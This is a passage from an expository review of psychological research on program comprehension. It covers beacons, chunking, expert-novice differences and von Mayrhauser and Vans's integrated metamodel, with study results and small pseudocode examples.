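Line 5 should send the reader back to the primary hypothesis. Someone with accounting experience might recognise a write-down, a reduction in the recorded value of goods that have become hard to sell. In that case the program calculates what the stock is worth, not what it cost, and the file name is misleading. But the reader could also keep the original hypothesis and decide that line 5 is a supplier's discount on old goods. Tiemens expects the second response to be more common, because people can rarely think of many alternative hypotheses that predict the same behaviour. A reader who sees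 a program print numbers in ascending order will probably keep believing that it sorts them, even after failing to find a sort.

Readers looking for one beacon also notice strong beacons for other things, so the search isn't purely top-down. Someone who sees a swap while searching for a running total is more likely to form a hypothesis about sorting later.

### Building upwards and leaving links open

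In Shneiderman and Mayer's model, published between Brooks's two papers, the reader starts from the statements. Short-term memory holds only about seven items, so a reader cannot absorb a program line by line and has to group the lines into chunks. Lines 3 and 4 of the inventory program might become "the cost of this item", and lines 1 to 6 might then become "the total for the stock".

This takes two kinds of knowledge. *Syntactic* knowledge covers the details of one language, such as how to write a loop. *Semantic* knowledge covers ideas that don't depend on a language, from what an assignment does to how an airline handles reservations. Shneiderman and Mayer thought that the resulting layered understanding was hard to forget and would let a programmer rewrite the program in another language fairly easily. They also thought that code that jumps around would be hard to chunk, because readers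 could no longer tell what a group of statements does from nearby lines alone.

An earlier experiment by Shneiderman supports the idea of chunks. People with different amounts of experience memorised a working program and one with its lines in random order, according to the *Extended Online Appendix* to a systematic review of comprehension research. Shneiderman concluded that experienced programmers stored several statements as a unit. But the experiment tested what readers remembered, and a reader who started from a guess about the whole program might store the same units.

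The two theories differ more clearly on what a reader is likely to miss. A bottom-up reader will read line 5 while grouping the lines of the loop, but may never learn why the program halves the amount. A top-down reader can confirm both the running total and the storage charge without paying much attention to line 5. A reader who recognises a beacon could also know within seconds what a program does, before its details are clear, and it is hard to see how chunking alone could make that possible.

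In Stanley Letovsky's 1986 model, readers can work both top-down and bottom-up. He recorded six professional developers thinking aloud as they added a feature to a program, and concluded that readers are opportunistic, using whatever clue seems likely to teach them the most. As von Mayrhauser and Vans describe his account, a reader's mental model has three layers. The *specification* contains the program's goals, the *implementation* contains its data structures and actions, and the *annotation* links each goal to the code that achieves it.

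Some of the links may be missing. A reader who knows that line 5 halves the amount but not why has what Letovsky called a *dangling purpose*. Readers try to fill these gaps with conjectures, which range from wild guesses to near certainties. Letovsky sorted them into conjectures about *why* something is there (the halving), *how* the program achieves a goal (such as including storage costs), and *what* something is (`RATE`).

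The specification is roughly a situation model, and the implementation is roughly a program model. Treating the links as a separate layer is useful because a reader could know a program's goal and what each line does without knowing whether those lines achieve the goal. The maintainer in Letovsky and Soloway's study who copied the line that counted changes had such a link, but it was wrong.

### Readers who know the application

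If top-down reading begins with a hypothesis about the world, programmers should read that way more often when they know the program's field. Teresa Shaft and Iris Vessey tested this in a 1995 study. They recorded 24 professional programmers thinking aloud as they read programs from a familiar field, accounting, and an unfamiliar one, hydrology. The programmers worked more from the top down on accounting and more from the bottom up on hydrology.

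This helps to reconcile Brooks with Shneiderman and Mayer, since both accounts could be true of the same person at different times. It also suggests that Pennington's programmers began with procedure not only because of their languages and training, but also because they probably knew little about reserving space for cables in industrial plants.

Knowledge of the field can also help readers who do not know the programming language well. The *Extended Online Appendix* summarises a 1988 study in which experts in this position relied on their knowledge of the application and of the type of program. But on Brooks's theory, as Tiemens explains it, knowledge of the application improves the primary hypothesis and the others near the top, while finding beacons and binding code depend on knowledge of programming. An accountant who had never programmed might guess correctly that the inventory program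 writes down old stock but be unable to find the line that does it.

Tenenberg goes further and argues that knowledge of the application is often irrelevant to the lower levels of a program. This is clearly true of some code, such as a search tree that stores a company's accounting records. Knowing about accounts would not help anyone understand how the tree stays balanced. A top-down reader of that code would need to be familiar with trees, so "domain knowledge" has to mean knowledge of whatever the particular code deals with.

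### Do readers really use beacons?

Susan Wiedenbeck ran the best-known early test. In experiments published in 1986, she had programmers study a sorting program briefly and then recall it. The beacon was the swap. Tiemens reports these rates of recall:

| | Beacon lines | Other lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 77% | 47% |
| Novices | 13% | 30% |

Experts recalled beacon lines better than other lines, and this difference was statistically significant, as was the difference between experts and novices on beacon lines. Novices seemed to recall the other lines better, but that difference was not significant. It may have arisen because they tended to recall the program from the top, and the swap was deep inside it. The other lines also included easy ones that contained only a word such as `begin` or `end`.

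These results show that experts remember the swap, but not that they used it to work out what the program was for. An expert who had recognised the sort in some other way would know that it needed a swap and could reconstruct the missing lines. Tiemens adds that experts sometimes recognised a sort without identifying which kind, which is possible without studying the code closely.

Wiedenbeck's later experiments, published in 1991, are better evidence because she changed the beacons and observed what readers concluded. In one, novices and advanced programmers studied programs whose beacons were either visible or disguised. In another, some of the programs contained a false beacon, a feature typical of a different kind of program. The participants described what each program did, rated their confidence and recalled the code. According to the *Extended Online Appendix*, false beacons tended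 to mislead people about what a program did, and advanced programmers relied on beacons more than novices did. The beacons must therefore have affected how people interpreted the programs, which the recall experiment could not establish.

Wyrich describes an eye-tracking study by Martha Crosby and colleagues that found at least two types of beacon: single lines that hint at what they do, and more complex ones that indicate a program's main goals. Names can be beacons as well as code patterns. *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* reports an experiment in which developers looked for defects in code whose names were words, abbreviations or single letters. The developers were 19 per cent faster on average with words, and abbreviations were not significantly better than letters.

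In *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension*, Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues (2017) scanned the brains of 11 people reading short pieces of Java to look for the effect of meaningful cues. In the bottom-up condition, the names gave no hint of the code's purpose, and participants worked out its output. In the other condition, participants had studied the code before the scan and had to decide whether each new version did the same thing as one they had seen. Brain areas associated with language and with combining meanings were less active in the second condition, and Siegmund and colleagues concluded that beacons make comprehension easier.

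But their data give little support for that conclusion. In the second condition, some versions had meaningful names and others had scrambled ones, such as `ayyaoAwyyaky` for `arrayAverage`. Comparing these versions isolates the effect of beacons, and it showed no significant difference. Activity could have been lower because participants had already studied the code, or because the task required only recognition. Siegmund and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have recognised the code without really comprehending it.

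The null result isn't strong evidence against beacons either. The sample was small, and participants had just memorised the programs. The published example of code without beacons still contains variables called `sum` and `average`, which strongly suggest that the program computes an average.

### Names that mislead professionals

In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers what six routines from widely used Java libraries did, with the routines' names hidden. For each routine, some developers saw the original variable names from the start. The others first saw single letters in their place, explained the routine as well as they could, and then saw the real names in two stages.

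For three of the routines, the names helped a great deal. These are the times the developers took to reach a correct answer:

| What the routine does | Original names | Letters first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverses part of a list | 2.5–8 minutes | 7–19 minutes |
| Finds the first place where any of several strings occurs | 2–7 minutes | 12.5–22 minutes |
| Extracts the text between pairs of tags | 6–15 minutes | 15–18 minutes |

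Names also helped readers notice details of the code. Everyone who began the first routine with single-letter names missed that the reversed section stops just before the end position, although the code subtracts one to achieve this. They noticed only after seeing the name `endIndexExclusive`. So a name can improve a reader's program model as well as suggest a purpose. A 1994 experiment by Barbee Teasley found a narrower effect in novices, who learned less about a program's function when its names were nonsense, but no less about its lower-level details.

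The results were very different for a routine called `replaceChars`. It takes text, a set of characters to look for and a set of replacements, and replaces each character it finds with the corresponding one. Given "hello", "el" and "ip", it replaces every *e* with *i* and every *l* with *p*, producing "hippo". An ordinary search-and-replace would look for "el" as a unit and produce "hiplo".

Four developers saw this routine with its original variable names, which included `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. Three soon said that the names made its purpose fairly clear and that they only had to confirm it was a simple replacement. One of them changed his mind after examining the code, but the other two kept their first interpretation, which was wrong. Everyone who had started with single-letter variable names identified the purpose correctly.

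Another routine shortens text by replacing the middle, and has an integer variable with the misspelled name `targetSting`. One developer who saw the original names gave up after 21 minutes, and another answered incorrectly. Everyone who started with letters in place of names again succeeded. Avidan and Feitelson did not choose these routines for their bad names, and realised how bad the names were only during the experiment.

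Only a handful of people read each version, so the study can't show how often names mislead. The developers who started with letters eventually saw the same misleading names as the others, but only after spending several minutes working out what the code did. The extra time and the repeated requests for an explanation may have helped them, but it seems likely that a misleading name also does less damage to someone who already has a program model to compare it with.

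The developers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. On a routine that repeats a string, developers who had started with letters gave correct answers tentatively; one put his confidence at 60 per cent and another at 80. The developers who misread `replaceChars` had thought almost immediately that its purpose was clear.

### Recognising a sort that doesn't sort

False beacons are the obvious danger, but a reader can also go wrong with a true one. The following routine is meant to put a list of `n` numbers in ascending order, with positions counted from 1:

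```
1  sort(list):
2      repeat n times:
3          for i from 1 to n - 2:
4              if list[i] > list[i + 1]: swap them
```

The routine has all the usual beacons for a sort, including the name, a pair of loops, a comparison and a swap. However, the loop on line 3 should run to `n - 1`. The routine never compares the last number with anything, so it turns 3, 2, 1 into 2, 3, 1. But it sorts 2, 1, 3 correctly because the largest number is already at the end, so a quick test might not reveal the mistake.

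A swap inside two loops is good evidence that code is meant to sort, since most code that does something else doesn't contain one. But it is almost no evidence that the code sorts *correctly*, because a faulty sort usually contains the same swap. The same is true of a name like `sort`, since a programmer who makes a mistake in the routine will normally still call it that.

Someone who recognises the beacons in this routine therefore forms a situation model that is right about what the programmer intended but wrong about what the program does. The reader may have almost no program model, and would not notice this just by recognising a sort. Brooks's test for complete understanding would not help either, because every line has an obvious purpose in a sort and so none is left unexplained. The reader will find the mistake only by following the inner loop to its last pass.

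## What experts represent and which details they miss

Experts recognise a sorting routine much faster than novices do, so they may have less reason to follow its inner loop. In the early 1980s, the psychologist Beth Adelson found that novices could beat experts on questions about how a program works. A decade later, another experiment found that experts knew more than novices about how a program's parts worked and where they were in the code. The two experiments tested different kinds of detail, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

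### Sixteen scrambled lines

Adelson (1981), in *Knowledge Structures of Computer Programmers*, tested how well five novices and five experts remembered 16 lines of code in a language called PPL. The lines came from three short routines, one that sorted and two that took random samples, and belonged to five syntactic categories, including assignments, conditionals and loops. Neither group knew how the lines fitted together. Adelson showed the lines one at a time in random order and asked participants to recall as many as they could. She repeated this nine times, with a new order each time.

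People tend to recall items together if they have stored them together. The novices grouped the lines by syntax, putting assignments with other assignments regardless of routine. The experts grouped them by routine, and all five recalled each routine's lines in the order a computer would run them. Adelson writes that the novices recalled significantly more lines than the experts, but this looks like a slip, since she also reports that every expert recalled all the lines.

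She concluded that experts organise code by what it does. But the lines of a routine serve one purpose and also run one after another, so the experiment can't show whether experts grouped them in memory by purpose or by execution order. Détienne thinks the results show that experts also use knowledge of control structure. That would fit Pennington's finding that control flow organised professionals' memory better than plans did.

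Five people per group is a very small sample, but other researchers found similar differences. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (Feitelson, 2015) describes a study in which McKeithen and colleagues asked 66 people to recall 21 keywords of the language ALGOL from different starting points. The more advanced programmers grouped the keywords in ways that better reflected programming concepts.

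Experts' categories can be further from the real world than novices' categories. Feitelson describes an experiment in which Weiser and Shertz asked undergraduates and graduate students to classify 27 programming problems. The undergraduates, who were the novices, tended to group the problems by application area, and the graduate students by the algorithm that would solve them. If a situation model has to be about things outside the program, only the novices' categories resembled one.

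### When novices did better than experts

Adelson's best-known experiment, published in 1984, compared 42 novices who had finished an introductory programming course with 42 of its teaching assistants. Her 1981 paper describes an experiment with the same basic design that used eight PPL programs. Participants first studied a flowchart until they felt they understood it. One version of the chart showed what the program did, and the other showed how it worked in more detail. They then saw the code together with a question, and Adelson timed their answers.

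Some questions were abstract and others concrete. In Feitelson's examples from the 1984 experiment, an abstract question asks about the shape of a matrix (a grid of values) that the program uses, and a concrete one asks which border of the matrix the program handles first. The 1981 paper reports these results:

| Flowchart | Question | Faster group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the program does | What it does | Neither |
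| How the program works | How it works | Neither |
| What the program does | How it works | Novices |
| How the program works | What it does | Experts |

The experts' disadvantage on concrete questions disappeared when the flowchart had prepared them for details. They could work at that level of detail, but they didn't seem to choose it normally.

The mismatched flowchart may have made the experts' difficulty worse, by encouraging them to ignore details before they were asked about one, but it can't be the only cause. Adelson also tested a condition without flowcharts, in which participants saw only the code before seeing it again with a question. The errors followed the same pattern as in the mismatched conditions, with novices doing well on how the programs worked and experts on what the programs did.

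In the 1981 version of the experiment, participants could see the code while they answered, so the experts did not need to remember it. They were slower because they had to work out something that the novices had already worked out or could work out more quickly. The result is therefore not evidence that experts forget details, although *Expertise as mental set*, a paper on how knowledge can hinder problem solving, cites the 1984 experiment as showing that expert programmers are worse than novices at recognising programs they have analysed.

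### Five features of an expert's understanding

Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993), in *Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts*, compared 20 students who had just finished a first Pascal course with 20 professionals who had a median of seven years' experience. Everyone spent 15 minutes studying a 135-line Pascal program that handled student data. It had a main program and nine other routines, some nested inside others, with meaningful names but no documentation. The researchers then took the listing away and asked 11 questions.

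They expected an expert's mental representation of a program to have five features. It would have layers, like the program itself. It would link the program's goals to the code that achieved them, contain familiar patterns, such as a search, and include the connections between parts of the program. It would also be *grounded* in the text, meaning that the expert would know where things were.

For each feature, Fix and colleagues asked at least one question that required it and one about similar material that did not. If experts simply had better memories, they should have done better on both. The table gives average scores, with experts first:

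| Feature | Question that requires it | Score | Comparison question | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | Which routines call which? | 6.0 and 3.4 of 7 | Name the routines | 4.3 and 2.9 of 7 |
| Links to goals | What are two of the routines for? | 5.2 and 2.8 of 7 | What is the whole program for? | 6.2 and 5.5 of 7 |
| Patterns | Label complex pieces of code | 3.7 and 1.7 of 4 | Label simple pieces | 4.0 and 3.7 of 4 |
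| Connections | What else does the program call this data? | 3.6 and 1.4 of 7 | Name the main variables | 4.8 and 3.9 of 7 |
| Grounding | Place the routines in an outline | 8.8 and 6.7 of 9 | Where do standard parts of any Pascal program go? | 9.3 and 9.1 of 10 |
| Grounding | Which routines contain which variables? | 5.6 and 1.7 of 10 | (as above) | |

Experts did significantly better on every question that required one of the features, and on none of the comparison questions. The evidence for layers is weaker than for some other features, because the difference only just passed the strict threshold Fix and colleagues set to allow for running 11 tests (p = 0.0043, with a limit of 0.0045). Experts also named more routines than novices did. That difference wasn't significant, but with 20 people in each group, it could still be real. An earlier study by Holt, Boehm-Davis and Schultz found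 no significant difference between novices and experts in the depth of their mental models.

For the question about patterns, participants saw the pieces of code again as they labelled them, so an expert could label a binary search without having seen the program it came from. The answers show that experts knew more patterns, but not that they had stored them as part of their understanding of this program.

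The evidence about links between goals and code is more convincing. Novices knew almost as much as experts about what the whole program was for, but much less about what the two routines contributed to it. Fix and colleagues also asked how those routines worked. On average, experts mentioned 2.9 of the four points the researchers looked for, and novices mentioned 0.85. This fits poorly with the idea that novices represent how a program works and experts represent what it does, because these novices knew roughly what the program did but very little about how it did it.

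Novices missed some information that was visible in the code, such as which routines called which. Fix and colleagues suggest that novices may read a program in a less useful order or may be bad at working through it by hand.

### Knowing where something is and knowing what it says

Fix and colleagues tested grounding only as knowledge of where things were in the program, whereas Adelson's concrete questions were about what the program did at a particular step. A reader can know that the sort is inside the routine that prints the class list and still not know when its loop stops.

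Fix and colleagues argue that knowing where information is in a program is useful because programmers can then find it again with little searching. If so, experts can forget many details, or never learn them, as long as they know when to go back and look. The experts' knowledge of locations was also incomplete. They placed nearly all the routines correctly but matched only 5.6 of 10 variables, and they often failed to recognise the same data under another name.

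The instructions also differed. Fix and colleagues told participants to study the program in detail, which a few of the professionals found odd because they normally read code with some aim, such as finding a bug. The researchers therefore claimed only that experts can build such a broad representation, not that they always do. This agrees with Adelson's finding that flowcharts also changed which questions experts were ready to answer.

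Program length may also matter. The routines in Adelson's recall experiment had only five or six lines each, and a novice who reads one statement at a time can probably get through a program of that size. In a program with nine routines, the same novice also has to keep track of calls and renamed data, and is less likely to understand how any one routine works.

It is also hard to say who counts as an expert. Adelson's experts in 1984 were teaching assistants, who had probably spent little time maintaining other people's code. Feitelson argues that being a student is only a rough proxy for ability, so student samples still have some value. But he concludes that beginners may be unsuitable for studies of program comprehension, because they often misunderstand the language itself. In one study he describes, 30 students completed a short course in BASIC and then explained nine basic statements.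 Only 27 per cent had a fully correct understanding of the median statement. Novices can therefore have an advantage on details only where they know what the statements mean.

In the university program study by Burkhardt and colleagues, the professionals did better than the students only on classes, their relations and the program's goals, averaging 5.0 out of 6 to the students' 4.4. Neither group did measurably better on details, whereas Adelson's novices had beaten the experts on them. But the students in this study were advanced, so they are a poor match for Adelson's beginners.

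Heinonen and colleagues reviewed 187 studies of programmers' mental models and found mixed results on expertise, though most studies found that novices were weaker at abstract understanding. There is much better evidence that expertise improves abstract understanding than that it makes people worse at details.

### What happens to the missing details

An expert might read the faulty sort whose inner loop stops at `n - 2` and later report that it stops at `n - 1`. The expert could have filled in `n - 1` from the usual plan for a sort when asked, but that doesn't explain whether they never took in `n - 2` or took it in and then forgot it.

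The difference matters for finding errors. A reader who never took in `n - 2` had no chance to notice that it was wrong, whereas one who did could have compared it with the usual value and might have caught the mistake, even if they later forgot the exact number. If readers rebuild details, their mistakes should also lean towards the conventional value, and they may feel sure of them.

There is direct evidence that programmers rebuild code when they recall it. One of Détienne's experienced programmers read a program in which a `repeat` loop contained a flag, a variable that records whether something has happened. Most of the participants had expected a `while` loop there, and this one later recalled the loop as `while`. A `repeat` loop tests its condition at the end of each pass, so it always runs at least once, but a `while` loop may not run at all. With an empty file, that difference could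 determine whether the program is correct. This is one person's mistake, but it is of the same kind as the other false memories Détienne collected and the conventional answers experts gave for Soloway and Ehrlich's unconventional programs.

The best evidence that experts sometimes fail to take in details comes from outside programming. In *Expert-Novice Differences on a Recognition Memory Test of Physics Diagrams*, Feil and Mestre showed pairs of specially constructed diagrams to physics experts and to people who had never taken college physics. The experts noticed many features that the novices missed, but in a few cases the novices noticed features that the experts missed. However, a memory test can't easily distinguish a feature that someone never noticed from one they quickly forgot. In programming, an eye-tracking study by Crosby and colleagues found that experts concentrated more than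 novices on the complex parts of the code, which would leave less attention for the parts that looked simple.

Soloway and Ehrlich's expert programmers recalled the critical lines of a program better when those lines were conventional. Experts in some other fields, by contrast, are especially good at remembering what departs from a pattern. *Expertise as mental set* describes a study in which radiologists remembered unusual features of X-rays better than novices did but were worse at recognising normal X-rays.

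This may be because radiologists look for abnormalities, while those programmers were trying to memorise code that worked. Readers also can't always tell whether a line of code is faulty from how unusual it looks. A counter starting at −1 looks odd, but many correct loops stop at `n - 2`, so a reader has to think about this particular loop to see that it stops too early.

Détienne describes a study by Widowski and Eyferth in which experts read ordinary programs largely from the top down and unusual ones more from the bottom up. An error that makes code look strange may therefore prompt the close reading needed to find it. Experts are probably most likely to miss small errors in otherwise conventional routines, which give them no such prompt. Détienne adds that people are more likely to miss errors in their own programs, because they have stronger expectations about what the code contains.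 Adelson's matched flowcharts suggest that experts can handle such details once they have a reason to look for them.

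## The integrated metamodel and switching between levels

An expert who decides to check a loop has to switch from thinking about what the code is for to working out what its statements do. Earlier theories allowed for such switches, but most described reading as going mainly in one direction. In the 1990s, Anneliese von Mayrhauser and Marie Vans of Colorado State University proposed that readers of large programs move between levels all the time. They called their account the *integrated metamodel* and compared it with recordings of professionals working on industrial code.

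### Three processes and a shared store of knowledge

Von Mayrhauser and Vans took the top-down part of their metamodel from Soloway and his colleagues, and the program and situation models from Pennington. The metamodel has three processes, each of which builds its own representation of the program, and a knowledge base that all three use.

| Part | What it takes in | What it produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
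| Program-model process | Code, comments and beacons, with knowledge of syntax and control structures | Blocks of statements, grouped by the order in which they run |
| Situation-model process | Blocks from the program model and hypotheses from the top-down process, with knowledge of the problem and of what programs do | A description of data flow and function that doesn't depend on the programming language |
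| Top-down process | Documents and code, with knowledge of the application, plans and rules of discourse | Hypotheses about the program, and smaller goals that would confirm them |
| Knowledge base | Whatever the reader learns or infers along the way | Stored knowledge for the three processes |

The top-down process builds the domain model. Von Mayrhauser and Vans's *Program Understanding Behavior During Debugging of Large Scale Software* (1997) illustrates the differences between the levels with the part of an operating system that decides which job runs next. The code that stores the waiting jobs belongs to the program model. The idea that this code forms a doubly linked list, a chain in which each item points to the ones before and after it, belongs to the situation model. The domain model contains what the reader knows about operating systems, such as the arguments for running jobs in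 order of arrival or giving each a turn.

Readers build each level by chunking and connect the levels by cross-referencing, as Pennington's best readers did. Each process can use what the others have produced, so a reader doesn't have to finish one representation before starting another.

### One maintenance episode

Von Mayrhauser and Vans illustrate switching with a reader who notices signs of a sort. Their outline is short, but an invented example can fill it in. Suppose people who share a printer complain that urgent jobs sometimes wait behind less urgent ones, and a maintainer finds this code:

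```
1  for pass from 1 to n - 1:
2      for i from 1 to n - pass:
3          if rank(job[i]) < rank(job[i + 1]): swap them

4  rank(job):
5      r = job.priority
6      if job.mark is "W": r = r + 10
7      return r
```

She begins with the loops and works out which jobs they compare, so she is building a program model. Then she notices the swap on line 3, a beacon that leads her to hypothesize that the code sorts the jobs, and she switches to the top-down process. To fill in the hypothesis, she has to find out whether the order is ascending or descending and what the code sorts by. Line 3 swaps two jobs when the earlier one has the lower rank, so the highest rank comes first. She expects the rank to be the job's priority, and line 5 supports this.

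Her idea of a sort doesn't explain line 6, however. She goes back to building the program model and works out that the statement adds ten to the rank of any job marked W. She can then restate this without referring to the code, as a sort in which some jobs get a bonus. That description belongs to the situation model.

To find out which jobs get the bonus, she searches for the place where the program sets the mark, and learns that it marks any job that has waited an hour. If she knows about queues, she will recognise that without the bonus, a steady supply of urgent jobs could keep an unimportant one waiting for ever. The behaviour people complained about may therefore be deliberate, and she has to decide whether ten is too large a bonus.

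A beacon, a hypothesis and a piece of unfamiliar code each caused a switch in this episode. The metamodel doesn't require that order. A maintainer who already knew how print queues work might have started by looking for the bonus.

### Reading everything or reading as needed

A *systematic* reader goes through code in order, often line by line, and tries to understand all of it. An *opportunistic* reader studies only what the task seems to require. Von Mayrhauser and Vans cite a 1986 study in which Littman and colleagues found that systematic readers were more successful at modifying code. They still consider the strategy unrealistic for large programs. Reading 40,000 lines in two hours would mean reading more than five lines a second. Opportunistic reading is feasible, but it leaves gaps, and changes based on a partial understanding are more likely to be wrong.

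Reading code systematically can involve more than bottom-up comprehension. In her doctoral thesis, *A Multi-Level Code Comprehension Model for Large Scale Software*, Vans (1996) analysed a session in which an engineer read one module roughly line by line. She identified seven kinds of reading episode, such as reading a block or working out how the program used a variable. None of them stayed purely at one level, and the engineer kept forming hypotheses about what the lines were for.

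Von Mayrhauser and Vans give several reasons why readers need more than one process to understand large systems. Building a full program model before anything else would overload readers, who have to summarise as they go to remember how the program works. Top-down reading depends on having seen something similar before, so it fails on unfamiliar code. Maintainers often know the application but not the programming language, or the reverse, and have to start from what they know.

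Vans's figures are consistent with this. Engineers working on a single module devoted 55 per cent of their actions to the program model and 16 per cent to the top-down process. For those working on an entire system, the figures were 22 and 57 per cent. But one group had only three engineers and the other two, and they had different tasks, so code size may not be the cause.

### Four professionals and 562 switches

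The most detailed evidence comes from Vans and colleagues, who recorded four professional programmers looking for faults in large programs. The programmers thought aloud as they worked, in sessions that typically lasted two hours. Von Mayrhauser and Vans first described the sessions in 1997, and a fuller analysis followed in 1999.

The researchers transcribed the recordings and classified each statement as a type of action at one of the three levels. For example, they classified "So clearly what this does is just flip a logical flag" as chunking at the program level. They took phrases such as "probably" and "I guess" as signs of a hypothesis. They counted a switch whenever two consecutive actions were at different levels.

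| Task | Knew the application? | Knew the code? | Domain | Situation | Program | Switches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix a terminal emulator | No | Somewhat | 14% | 46% | 40% | 118 |
| Understand a bug in project management software | Yes | No | 34% | 26% | 40% | 192 |
| Fix an operating system | Yes | Slightly | 37% | 13% | 50% | 127 |
| Track down a bug in a client-server program | Yes | Well | 47% | 30% | 23% | 125 |

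The percentages are shares of each person's actions, not of the time spent, so a long silent search could count for less than a few quick remarks.

Only the programmer working on the terminal emulator was an expert in the language he had to read. He knew little about communication protocols, the program's subject, and spent most of the session moving between the program and situation levels. He took 55 actions to work out what one acronym meant, and his main hypothesis about the bug eventually failed. The programmer who switched levels most often knew about project management software but had never seen the code. Vans and colleagues suggest that he had to connect what he knew to the code in small steps.

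Together, the four performed 1,485 actions and switched levels 562 times, or more than once a minute. They switched in every possible direction. The most common switch was from the program level to the situation level (129 times), and the least common was from the domain level to the situation level (67 times).

There would have been more switches, about 930, if each person's actions had occurred in random order, so the programmers tended to stay at a level for a while before leaving it. This affects how to interpret the significance tests in the 1999 paper, which Vans and colleagues used to identify patterns of switching that were unlikely to be due to chance. For the programmer on the client-server system, switches from the domain level to the program level were highly significant because he made so few of them, about 14, when a random order would have produced about 42.

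### The part played by hypotheses

The four programmers formed 206 hypotheses, spread fairly evenly over the three levels. They confirmed 83, abandoned 93 and found 30 to be wrong. Vans and colleagues were surprised that the programmers abandoned so many, because Brooks had expected readers to look for another way to confirm a hypothesis before dropping it. However, the researchers counted a hypothesis as abandoned if the programmer never mentioned it again, so the programmers may have confirmed or rejected some of the 93 without saying so.

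The programmer working on the terminal emulator mostly abandoned hypotheses about the code, and the one working on the client-server program mostly abandoned hypotheses about the application. Vans and colleagues take this as a sign that people abandon hypotheses more easily in areas they know well. But each programmer also formed more hypotheses at that level than at either of the other two, so he had more to abandon there.

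Using Letovsky's categories, the researchers classified 112 hypotheses as about what something was, 85 as about how the program did something, and only 9 as about why. They were worried that so few were about why, since a repair made without knowing the reason for a design can damage the program. In the printer example, deleting line 6 would stop the complaints about urgent jobs, but some unimportant jobs might then never print.

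In the metamodel, hypotheses are one thing that makes readers change level. Vans's thesis, which covers 11 engineers including these four, allows a rough check. The engineers changed level in their next action after 47 per cent of their 561 hypotheses, compared with about 40 per cent of actions in general. Hypotheses therefore seem to lead to switches only slightly more often than other actions do.

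Sometimes an engineer could settle a hypothesis without reading any code. An engineer who was moving a set of programs to a different kind of computer guessed that one of them was a ping-pong game. He looked the program up in the manual and found that it simulated a gas in a heated box.

### Small samples and fixed categories

Four people are too few to support general conclusions, and Vans and colleagues acknowledge this by calling theirs "working hypotheses". The four also differed in task, programming language, knowledge of the application and familiarity with the code, so we can't tell which of these caused any difference between them. The researchers reply that such studies are expensive and that this one observed real work on real systems. The other engineers in Vans's thesis were adding features, adapting programs to other systems or only trying to understand them, and they also switched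 between levels often. Switching therefore probably isn't limited to debugging, although all 11 sessions came from the same research project and were coded with the same scheme.

The coding scheme is a more serious problem. The researchers started with a list of actions from earlier research by Iris Vessey and added new types as they found them, so they could discover unexpected kinds of behaviour. But they assigned every action to one of the metamodel's three levels, which they had chosen before analysing the recordings, so the study could not have found that readers work at two levels or five.

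The boundaries between the levels are also unclear. The coding rules in the 1999 paper place statements about what an operating system does at the situation level, but the researchers' example places knowledge of operating systems in the domain model. Two consecutive remarks about the same operating system could therefore count as a switch even if the speaker kept thinking in the same way. Vans recognises that coding may not be objective and describes the usual safeguard, in which two judges code the same material and typically agree about 90 per cent of the time. The 1999 paper doesn't report an agreement rate.

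The researchers also recorded what people talked about but did not test what they understood. A programmer who makes many remarks about the application might have an accurate situation model or, like some of Pennington's weaker readers, an account with little basis in the code.

### What would count against the metamodel

If readers can start at any level and switch to any other at any time, it is hard to think of a session the metamodel could not describe, so its fit with observed sessions does not explain them.

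Vans's thesis provides a partial reply: the four professionals moved up to the domain level 161 times and down from it 160 times, whereas purely top-down readers would only move down and purely bottom-up readers would only move up. The totals almost have to match, because a reader must return to a level before leaving it again. These counts rule out strictly one-way reading, but few researchers believed in that. In Brooks's model, readers revise their hypotheses after looking at the code, and Vans describes Pennington's model as "quite flexible", with information passing both ways between the program and situation models.

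A better defence is that the metamodel predicts *when* people will work at each level. For example, readers who don't know the application should do little top-down work until they learn more about it. Both engineers in the thesis who lacked this knowledge devoted less than 20 per cent of their actions to the top-down process. Seven of the nine who had it devoted about a third or more, but the other two devoted only 12 and 17 per cent. Vans explains that one of them had worked with the code for years and didn't need to rebuild his understanding, while the other was reading line by line. Both explanations are plausible, but she gave them after seeing the results. If experience, task and strategy can each explain an exception, the prediction doesn't rule out much.

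Von Mayrhauser and Vans also wanted their research to lead to better tools for maintainers, and even a loose theory might help with that. The four professionals most often needed explanations of concepts from the application (41 times) and information connecting the levels (33 times). *An Examination of Software Engineering Work Practices* questions the assumption that studying programmers' mental models is an efficient way to design tools. A designer could act on these needs without accepting the metamodel.

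A fairer test of the theory would look at what triggers the switches. If the metamodel is right, readers should move to the top-down process more often just after noticing a beacon than at other times, and to the program model more often just after meeting code they don't recognise. The 1999 paper counts switches but doesn't report how often each trigger came before one. Researchers could mark the beacons and unfamiliar passages in advance, then have other people code the transcripts without seeing the marks. If switches were no more common after their predicted triggers than at other times, the metamodel's explanation of switching would be wrong, however often people switched.

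Vans suggests that readers switch between levels less once they have connected them. In her data, there were 46 switches per 100 actions for engineers who knew little about the code, 37 for those who knew it somewhat and 33 for those who knew it well. But these were different people with different tasks, so another test could follow the same people as they get to know a system. If they kept switching just as often after months with the same code, that would count against her explanation.

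Koenemann and Robertson observed a stricter rule: experts read bottom-up only where code is directly relevant or their hypotheses fail. If readers of large systems also follow this rule, their behavior would be consistent with the metamodel, which allows any sequence, but the metamodel would be unnecessary because the simpler rule would predict when readers turn to the details. Evidence that professionals often study code that is not directly relevant while they still have a working hypothesis would favor the metamodel.

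## How to measure which model a reader has built

Researchers testing theories like the integrated metamodel can't directly observe what a reader has understood, so they give people tasks involving the code and infer a mental model from how well they do them. That inference depends on what counts as understanding, which few experimenters have defined. Wyrich argues that most let the task define it, so comprehension becomes whatever the questions test.

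Wyrich's own definition treats code comprehension as both an intentional act and a "degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code". A researcher judges the degree by comparing the reader's mental model with the actual code, given the reader's goals. For example, someone who only has to change how the order program formats its result has understood enough after finding line 13. He also distinguishes what the code does, what it should do and what its author intended. A reader can know one of these without the others, so a single comprehension score may not distinguish a program model from a situation model.

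### What researchers usually measure

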